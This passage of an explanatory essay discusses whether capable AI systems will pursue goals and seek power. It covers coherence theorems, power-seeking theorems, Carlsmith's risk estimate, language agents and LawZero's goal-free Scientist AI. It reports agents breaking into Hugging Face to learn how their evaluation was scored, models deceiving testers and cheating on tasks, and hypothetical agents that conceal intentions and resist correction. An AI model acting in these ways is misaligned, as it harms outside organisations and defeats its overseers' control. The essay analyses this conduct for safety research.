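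John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had proved the exact result decades earlier, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, restates it. The agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome *ω* a probability. Its preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: it can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent.
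- Transitivity: if it likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, it likes *L* at least as much as *N*.
- Independence: mixing *L* and *M* with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers.
- Continuity: small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference.

If all four hold, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M* exactly when

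$$\sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

The argument about AI combines this theorem with the money pump, in which an agent that breaks the axioms sometimes gives up something it values for nothing. On this argument, very capable AI systems won't do that, so they will act to maximise expected utility. Omohundro and others inferred that such systems will protect themselves and seek resources. Yudkowsky allowed that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but added that people would be unlikely to spot the remaining lapses of a machine much cleverer than they are, so it would still look consistent to them.

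### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah, who had found the assumption of a utility maximiser running through so much writing on AI risk, replied that maximising expected utility puts no limit on behaviour at all. Take any rule of behaviour *π*, and let the utility function score each action *a* in light of the whole history *h* that came before it:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

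Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot twitching on the floor perfectly maximises the one that rewards exactly those twitches. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this argument before arguing against it, and compares the robot with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't taken the traveller's money for nothing, because the traveller wanted a few days in Paris. The courier firm's system might likewise prefer to use each van in turn.

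This can look like a trick, and Gustafsson rejects it. He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other, and he argues that no rational agent would care whether it once had the chance to keep van A for free. His argument restores the money pump as a criticism of the buyer. It is less useful for forecasting what AI systems will do, because it relies on a standard for what is worth caring about, and the theorem does not show that a trained system will meet that standard.

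The philosopher Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Harris explains in *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?* that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility doesn't let us predict its behaviour unless we also know its utility function. We could guess the function from how developers train the system, but then our predictions would depend mostly on what we know about the training.

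Defenders of the argument readily appeal to training. Reinforcement learning that grades results will penalize a system for going in circles, and hardly any training environment would teach it to prefer circular trades. That seems right, and some defenders may well have meant this all along. But it is an argument about how people train AI systems, and Shah never denied that such arguments could succeed.

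### Preferences with gaps

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to an earlier step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms to a utility function, but it doesn't show that violating an axiom leaves an agent open to exploitation or otherwise worse off. Thornley examined the other theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none of them shows this either. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it concerns strategies that leave an agent needlessly worse off, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

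Completeness is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. For most people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with one such gap violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

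A money pump against gaps could start with an agent that has a perfect egg, prefers it to a scratched one, and has a gap between the album and either egg. The agent might swap the perfect egg for the album and then the album for the scratched egg, which would leave it worse off. Its preferences permit both swaps but don't require them, so it can protect itself by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the perfect egg, it would refuse the scratched one and keep the album. Thornley proves that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's own pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't work against this agent either.

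Gustafsson and Thornley differ over whether a rational choice can depend on the past. Gustafsson assumes that it depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because the agent has to remember the egg. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about who is right, but a forecast about AI requires only that such agents are possible, and a program can easily keep a list of the offers it has refused.

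Some critics reply that an agent with one gap in its preferences will behave almost exactly like a utility maximiser. Thornley accepts this, but an agent could have a great many gaps, and then its behaviour might be quite different.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. According to Harris, avoiding it in general is computationally intractable, and most of the situations where it would help never come up. Companies compete hard, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like the van buyer's even when every director's preferences are consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that maximising expected utility isn't always the best use of limited resources.

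### How strong is the pressure?

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could in principle behave in any way, but thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from this, because coherence might still make some behaviour much more likely. She describes three ways this could happen. An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its makers might revise them because they want a product that works, or more consistent agents might do better in competition.

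Her best example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evenings alone, when the ordinary membership was $5. An outside observer could invent a utility function that these choices maximise. But if the assistant prefers better memberships and lower prices, and has weighed them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and both it and its owner have a reason to change how it chooses.

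Grace expects the repaired assistant to resemble the old one with less waste, and so to push harder towards the same outcomes. An agent that valued a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve, and would be very unlikely to start valuing some exact sequence of swaps. If so, agents do tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

This is a claim about a tendency, and Grace doesn't know how strong the tendency is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made people consistent. It is also unclear whether coherence arguments apply at all to a system that has no preferences beyond a habit of behaving in certain ways.

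So nobody has shown that a very capable AI system must pursue goals. Richens, Everitt and Abel more recently proved, in a theorem Levine describes, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an observer can extract from its choices. Nobody has proved the converse, that a system with such a model must have goals.

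### Superintelligence as a set of services

If logic doesn't settle whether a very capable AI system must pursue goals, the answer depends on what people build. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) offered a detailed alternative to the single superintelligent agent. He thought studies of advanced AI had borrowed an idealised model of a human decision-maker, although the AI systems of the time were quite unlike minds. He proposed looking at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks they perform.

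He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. A bank organized this way might use one system to score loan applications, another to draft letters and a third to check the scores for errors. To start lending to farmers, the bank would use a development service to build and test a new scoring system. Each system has a bounded task, with limits on its time and resources, so it gains nothing from acquiring more of either for later. Together, the services could still become as general as any single mind, because they include a service that develops new ones.

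Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. He pointed out that this research is itself a set of tasks, which specialised tools could automate one by one. Advances in AI could then speed up further advances without any system modifying itself, whereas many writers had imagined an agent that rewrites its own code and grows rapidly more intelligent. By the time someone could easily build a powerful agent of that kind, the world would already have services at a superintelligent level, so the agent would have much less to add. Agents still exist in Drexler's model, as "a class of service-providing products", but progress doesn't depend on them.

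One objection is that many valuable jobs don't divide neatly into separate tasks. Someone running a company spends years making decisions that depend on the results of earlier ones. People would be slow at linking the tasks together, and an AI system that linked them would look a lot like an agent. Human approval may not help much either, because a manager who approves a plan too complicated to understand is just carrying out the AI's decisions. Drexler himself listed serious risks in the services model, including that it could make dangerous agents easier to build and that agent-like behaviour might emerge from a collection of services.

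Another objection is that Drexler expected specialised systems for specialised tasks, but a language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions with the same weights. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he reviewed his report and conceded that this generality considerably weakened his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

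He nevertheless found support for his main idea in language models, which had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it or pursuing goals, and which developers were adapting to particular jobs. He was less reassured by how easily a model can play a character. A system with no goals of its own can play an agent that has them, and its actions in that role have real effects if it is connected to real tools.

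### What training produces by default

A language model's training begins with a stage in which it only learns to predict text. Nothing at this stage rewards the model for changing the world, which supports Drexler's view. Later stages now include reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers. Levine observes that the reward function in this kind of training "encodes an objective explicitly", so one might expect the finished model to pursue that objective.

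It often doesn't, as Levine also notes, especially when the model meets situations unlike those in its training. During training, reward changes the model's weights and strengthens whatever habits happened to earn it. The maze-running model that collected useless keys may have picked up its habit in a similarly indirect way.

There is also some reason to expect the resulting goals to be short-lived. Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes, and a system that used one episode to gather resources for the next would earn less reward in the first, so training would tend to select against this behavior. But a system that learns to pursue a goal may not learn to stop when the episode ends, since its behavior during training might be the same either way.

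Learning to predict text doesn't by default give a system its own goals, even if the system becomes very capable. However, the full training that companies now use does by default make models better at steering towards the goal of an assigned task. It is an open question whether this training also gives them aims that outlast the task, and GLM-5.3's occasional reasoning about future models is a reason to keep investigating.

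### Why people would build agents anyway

According to the economic argument, companies have a reason to build AI systems that pursue goals, even if goals wouldn't arise by accident. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in a 2016 essay on why tools tend to turn into agents. A tool that recommends an action has to wait for a person to approve it and carry it out, so a company that lets the system act will work faster and at lower cost. Branwen added that agents are also better at learning and thinking. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to consult other software will give better answers than one that can't.

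In 2019, Shah largely agreed that economic pressure favors AI systems that pursue goals. People have goals and want help with them, and systems that search for ways to achieve a goal can find solutions nobody would have thought of. The usual example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players in a 2016 match against a champion. But Shah argued that the economic case applies to the person and the AI system together. Someone could decide each morning what needs doing and let the system plan only as far as the evening. Together they would pursue long-term goals, even though the AI alone would not.

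Looking for alternatives to AI agents would be pointless if every capable system had to have goals. But if companies build agents because agents are useful, an equally useful design without goals of its own could compete with them. Several research groups are trying to produce one.

### The market in late 2026

The economic forecast has been largely accurate. Levine contrasts the first chatbots, which only answered prompts, with newer systems that can use websites, run programs they have written and complete long projects. The large AI companies now sell such agents to businesses and the public.

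The best measure of how much AI systems do unaided is the time horizon. Researchers give them software tasks, time how long each task takes a skilled person, and find the task length at which a system succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that this horizon has grown from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours, or two working days, as of May 2026. It doubled roughly every seven months over that period, and faster towards the end. Even if it doubled only every seven months from now on, it would reach about thirty-two hours by December.

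A sixteen-hour horizon means that the system fails half the tasks that would take a person sixteen hours. The system itself may work for a very different length of time. Software is unusually easy to test, so the figure may not apply to jobs such as managing a hospital ward. The horizon also measures success at tasks that somebody else has chosen, so it is strong evidence that the system can do useful work autonomously but weak evidence that it has goals of its own.

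Drexler's forecast has a more mixed record. He was wrong to expect little demand for general agents, and one model now commonly does work that he would have divided among many. He was more accurate about how people buy agents. A customer typically gives an agent a job and pays the company for the service, which fits his description of agents as products. AI systems also help make other AI systems, for example by generating training data and grading answers, without any one model rewriting itself.

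Bounded tasks look less likely to provide the safety benefit that Drexler hoped for. Levine writes that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site after getting it from another AI agent rather than a human. Drexler had listed emergent behaviour of this kind as a risk.

To a large extent, capable AI systems already pursue goals because people want them to, if a goal can be a task that a customer sets and the system works towards through many steps of its own choosing. There is far less demand for a system that keeps pursuing something after the customer has stopped wanting it. If such systems appear, it will probably be as a side effect of training or of agents influencing one another, and we can't judge how likely that is from sales figures.

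## Why do many researchers expect the worst outcomes to come from agents?

Researchers who prioritize risks from agents argue that an agent could do permanent harm to everyone and resist every attempt to stop it. They usually accept that tools can also harm a great many people. Companies build AI agents because customers want them, but that demand is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

### Scale, permanence and resistance to correction

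Bostrom compares disasters by their scope (how many people they affect) and their severity (how badly), as Vold and Harris explain in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021). An existential catastrophe is extreme in both, while a thinner ozone layer would affect a very large number of people but much less severely.

Comparing agents with tools is easier if we separate a harm's scale, its permanence and its resistance to correction. A disaster can be enormous and still leave survivors who rebuild. Vold and Harris report that experts consider human extinction through nuclear war fairly unlikely, partly because the explosions themselves wouldn't reach everyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to AI, requiring anyone who predicts extinction to explain why people living far apart, in very different conditions,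 would all fail to intervene, adapt or recover.

A capable agent could keep causing harm despite people's efforts to stop it. A much more capable version of the bank's rescheduling agent would be better at getting round each new rule. It might also hide what it was doing, so that the harm grew for years before anyone noticed. If it could pay for its own computers and run copies of itself, people couldn't stop it just by refusing to work with it. The scoring tool that misread monthly incomes did none of these things.

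Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares a power-seeking agent with a crashed plane or a melted-down nuclear plant. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike such an agent, it doesn't try to stop people from cleaning it up. AI systems that don't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people take it away. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how these systems could threaten humanity as a whole before people noticed and corrected the problem.

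Carlsmith weakens the contrast by conceding that diseases and computer viruses are a closer comparison than nuclear waste, because they spread and survive countermeasures without any intelligence. The argument also depends on people wanting to switch off a harmful tool and being able to manage without it.

Agents can conceal their intentions, and tools have no real equivalent. An agent with long-term goals may behave well for years after its release because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk of getting caught. Ten years of safe traffic is good evidence that a bridge is sound, but ten years of good behaviour is weaker evidence about a capable agent, since an agent waiting for a better opportunity would have the same record.

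### The argument from instrumental convergence

The usual explanation for why an agent would resist correction is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for many of the same means.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button switches it off for good. The right button takes it to a room with three doors, each leading to a different situation in which it will stay. We don't know which of these four endings the agent would like best, so we draw a reward for each independently from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that wants the most reward will press the right button with probability 3/4. With 99 doors, the probability would be 99/100. The agent doesn't have to value its own survival to make this choice, because being switched off is only one of many possible endings.

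Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this idea into a set of theorems. (One of the colleagues was Shah, who had objected to the assumption that advanced AI must maximise a utility function.) They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power an agent has in a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

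Here *R* is a reward function, and *V\** is the total reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted perfectly. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. It then averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

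If we draw each reward uniformly between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room with three doors has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So an agent does better in the room than switched off, on average across the goals it might have.

The theorems also do not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and the switched-off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for many kinds of environment. If the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a dead player is stuck on a single "game over" screen,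 while a living one can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's own score.

These results apply to agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely in that position. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that needn't be optimal. The extended argument requires only that changing some setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. It doesn't cover an agent that picks the same option under every setting.

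The proof does not show that avoiding shutdown leads to harming people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when this happens.

### Is useful power the same as power an agent would seek?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes two claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would be useful to an agent if it had it, and that the agent would be rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people achieve their goals, yet few people try to become one. Whether it is rational to pursue power also depends on the time and resources required, the chance of failure and what else the agent could be doing. An AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible would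 be foolish to gather resources first, since the milk would arrive later. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on the claim about pursuit, because they are about what AI systems will do.

To test that claim, Gallow grants that a superintelligent AI will have desires, and that we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. With more options or several steps, however, he finds that the AI will be biased towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later.

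The last bias also makes our agent press the right button. Gallow describes a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when the player takes one. A player with random desires will probably wait on the first day, because the prize it wants most is probably still to come. Gallow accepts this arithmetic but doubts that we can infer much about danger from it.

One reason is that having more choices is different from staying alive. In another of his games, the AI can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. The bias towards later choices makes it likely to play roulette. Eliminating humanity might also leave the AI with fewer choices, because other agents constantly give it decisions to make.

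Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly pick neither. He concludes that the three biases give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that even the bias towards keeping one's goals is doubtful, because instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve them.

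In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks how much power an agent would seek. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would want power so badly that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded, which is a much stronger claim than that agents often want some power.

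Thorstad objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't support this stronger claim. The theorems show that agents with many different rewards would avoid being switched off. People therefore couldn't rely on an off switch if an agent were already trying to take over, but this doesn't show that an agent would try to take over. In the theorems, power just means a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wanted only to save whales would seek it.

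Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace the single switched-off state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains more options than the rest of the environment, and the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either engineers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would realise that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which implies that the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

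His remaining objection is that the possible rearrangements of an agent's rewards tell us little about which rewards it is likely to have. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, so most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime. The person isn't just lucky to be decent, because upbringing and character don't produce values at random. Similarly, developers train AI systems for particular purposes. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) similarly objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. Turner and colleagues had noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

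These objections are strong against any argument that starts from random goals, but weaker against a simpler argument about the goals people actually give to agents. The bank's rescheduling agent can't reduce defaults after the auditors switch it off, and we can see this without counting reward functions. An agent with a long and difficult task has some reason to keep running, keep its access and get more computing power. How far it would go depends on its other goals, and so on its training.

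### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith sets out a full argument that such agents could cause a catastrophe. He deliberately doesn't assume that they maximise expected utility, so his argument doesn't depend on the disputed theorems about coherent preferences.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Each premise is a prediction about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

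| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Running product | Does it need agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Yes |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Yes |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Yes |
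| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | Yes |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | As worded |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | No |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

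The first four premises make no sense without agents, because they are about systems that plan and faults in those systems' objectives. The fifth mentions power-seeking, but people could in principle lose their power permanently without any AI trying to take it. The last is a judgement about how bad the result would be, and it would still hold if a collection of tools had caused that result. In a world with no agents, the probability of this catastrophe would therefore be zero, whatever the probability of others. Carlsmith notes that he is examining one specific worry and that AI might cause an existential catastrophe in other ways.

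As of late 2026, companies are plainly willing to build systems that plan, and some of those systems surpass most experts at tasks such as hacking and mathematical research. If we treat the first two premises as certain and leave the other four estimates unchanged, the product rises to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or just under 10 per cent. But those four estimates are old, and someone who has watched agents develop since 2021 should probably revise them too, and might do so in either direction.

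Carlsmith called his estimates unstable. He pointed out that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can produce a misleadingly low number, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. He also thought the concern of his friends and colleagues, many of whom worked on AI risk, might have influenced him. The estimates are more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right. Gallow and Thorstad, for instance, direct most of their criticism at the claims that such systems would be hard to make safe and that some of them would seek power.

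### Goals written in ordinary language

Another reply is that people will build agents, but the kind they are building is safer than the kind researchers feared. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this case in 2023 for what they call language agents. A language agent consists of a large language model and files in which software records the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. In one experiment, which placed a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville, an agent named Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day persuading other residents to vote for him. Anyone could read his plans in his files.

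Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three familiar problems. The first is that developers often reward the wrong thing. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system learned to circle a small lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Developers can tell a language agent to win the race, using words that its language model can already interpret.

Systems can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. One system that was supposed to collect apples learned during training to pick up shields against monsters, and it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. A language agent, they say, can tell that a shield is only a means of protection. The remaining problem is that a neural network's reasons are hard to read. A language agent's plans, however, are written in the file.

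They start from Carlsmith's last four figures, which give roughly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe once general AI exists, and conclude that language agents should reduce that chance about tenfold. This requires large changes to the figures. For example, lowering the third, fourth and fifth premises from 40, 65 and 40 per cent to 15, 50 and 15 per cent brings the product to about 1 per cent.

Thorstad supports them with a small test based on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong goals, such as putting a little too much weight on whether people drink green tea. But he thinks no known example of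 a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the extreme error that a catastrophe would require, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

This reply works well against the old picture of a brilliant machine that takes every instruction literally. It is less convincing about what agents will do when a task is hard and a forbidden method would help, because an agent can understand a rule without following it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention that the language model InstructGPT explained how to steal without getting caught. Its developers had trained it to answer harmless questions helpfully, and it seems to have learned to answer harmful ones helpfully too.

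A readable file also controls an agent only to the extent that the underlying model acts on it. In 2023 most language agents were ordinary chat models with extra software around them. Developers now train models extensively on long tasks, and this can produce habits that aren't written in any file. OpenAI has also had difficulty following some of its models' written reasoning, which weakens the claim that plans in ordinary language are easy to check.

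### Do recent incidents show unintended goals?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

The agents might have broken in to serve a goal of their own, or they might have been pursuing their assigned task with too little regard for the limits on how to do it. METR's finding fits the second explanation better, because knowing how the evaluators score an agent is useful for doing well in the evaluation but has little obvious use afterwards. An agent with a lasting aim would probably keep pursuing it in other settings, including ones where doing so didn't help with the assigned task. METR's account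 of the motive gives no sign of that.

The case is still an example of agentic risk, because nobody intended the agents to attack another company to get that information, even if somebody did intend them to do well in the test. It also fits the milder form of instrumental convergence, in which an agent works out for itself that it needs something and tries to get it. It gives little support to the stronger claim that agents will seek power without limit, since the information they sought was closely tied to a single test.

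The attack does count against the hope that a capable model's understanding will keep it within bounds, because the agents carried on even though, as Großmann noted, they had recognised that they were overstepping. Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack. The attack falls far short of the extreme misalignment he wanted evidence of, but it involved some of the most capable systems in the world rather than a toy program that collects keys.

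Earlier evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. GPT-5's deception in Apollo Research's tests depended heavily on its instructions, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in pursuit of the task it had been given. GLM-5.3's reasoning about future models is the clearest exception, because it concerned something beyond the task.

The 2026 attack is relevant to severity because agents acted together against an outside organisation without waiting for human approval, which no faulty scoring tool could do. It did not demonstrate permanent harm. The attack supports Carlsmith's argument by making it more plausible that some systems in use will seek access or resources in unintended ways. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would then fail to regain control, which is most of what separates a serious incident from an existential catastrophe.

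The distinction between a lasting goal and a task pursued without limits also affects what developers should do. If an agent has hidden goals, developers need to find them and remove them through better training. If it oversteps because its task is hard, the risk depends more on which tasks people assign, how long the agent may work on them and what it can access. Such an agent might stop seeking power once it finished its task, but it could do a lot of damage before then.

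## Can powerful AI be built without goals of its own?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about AI had overlooked a safer kind of system. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver is free to ignore. He thought a far more capable AI could also be a tool that calculates an answer and shows it to someone. Bostrom considered a closely related idea, an oracle that only answers questions.

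Limiting a system to answering questions doesn't by itself remove its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that people act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle with goals could pursue them through its users. If it wanted its forecasts to be accurate in the long run, for instance, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable. Earlier work on oracles looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that already existed. LawZero instead wants to train a system that is very unlikely to develop goals, and calls its design the Scientist AI.

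### Recording who claimed what

A language model can pick up people's purposes along with their text, so LawZero's design begins by rewriting the training data, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record of who made a claim and when. For example, the claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would be recorded as something Ptolemy wrote, which is true even though the claim is false. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if flat-Earth posts flooded the internet, a model trained on the raw text would tend to repeat them, while a Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who post them.

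A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. An example in LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but they concern which word comes next. The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

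where *y* is the statement, *x* is any context that comes with the question, and $D_n$ is the rewritten dataset of *n* records. The prior, $P_0$, gives a starting probability to every possible causal explanation of the world and favours the simpler ones.

Suppose a drug initially has a 30 per cent chance of working, and its manufacturer says that it works. If manufacturers say this about 95 per cent of the drugs that work and 80 per cent of those that don't, the claim raises the chance only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or 34 per cent. A system that took the claim as fact would already be certain that the drug works. An independent trial then succeeds. If such trials succeed for 80 per cent of working drugs and 10 per cent of the others, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

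Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for questions about the whole world, so the Predictor approximates it. Another component, the Explainer, proposes facts that might bear on a question. When the data record a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true, along with other explanations such as its author's motives. The Predictor gives each proposed fact a probability, and the system averages over several sets of these facts. The Explainer can safely suggest a misleading argument as long as the Predictor judges it neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a trustworthy verifier checks the work of an untrusted prover.

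LawZero has not yet shown how to rewrite the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies what the rewritten data must look like but doesn't give a complete algorithm for producing it. In a hospital record, a blood pressure reading might count as a measurement, but the diagnosis is a doctor's judgement, and a program would have to make this distinction in millions of cases. The paper also assumes, without testing it, that a Predictor trained largely on records of claims will correctly understand plain factual questions in fields where direct measurements are rare.

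### Training without a stake in the outcome

If a bank used reinforcement learning to train its loan-rescheduling agent, the reward would arrive after the agent's actions had taken effect. Payment holidays would lead to fewer recorded defaults, so training would make the agent more likely to offer them. In this way, the agent would learn to bring about a future with fewer recorded defaults.

LawZero requires the Predictor's training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. Training compares the Predictor only with the posterior, which depends on a dataset the developers fixed beforehand. The developers can't choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better after its release, but they may add later events to the dataset for the next training run, as ordinary observations.

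To make this precise, Bengio and colleagues consider ways of relabelling possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. For each such relabelling *σ*, they define a new Predictor *σQ*, which answers each question as *Q* would answer its relabelled version:

$$(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

The training objective *J*, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, is consequence-invariant if $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$ for every such *σ*. The training process is consequence-invariant if

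$$\Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \Pr(Q \to Q')$$

where $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that a single training step turns the Predictor $Q$ into $Q'$. So training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap between futures that the prior can't tell apart.

Suppose two towns are equally likely to get a new factory, and the investor will follow the Predictor's forecast. A training process that favored one Predictor because its forecasts would bring the factory to the northern town would break the rule, since it would have to favor a different Predictor if the towns swapped places. Rewarding accurate forecasts about either town would not break the rule.

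The strength of this protection depends on the symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the forecasts influence which way it goes. A consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues call the number of usable symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyse it. They also concede that it would be hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training had followed the rule.

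### When the system withholds an answer

A Predictor with no goals would not itself refuse to help a poisoner. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor might put the chance at 55 per cent, but the scaffold around it would first check what is likely to happen if the user sees that answer.

The designers choose a harmful event *H*, and the Predictor estimates its probability both if the system releases the answer *q* and if it stays silent. The guardrail compares the two on a scale of log-odds, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$:

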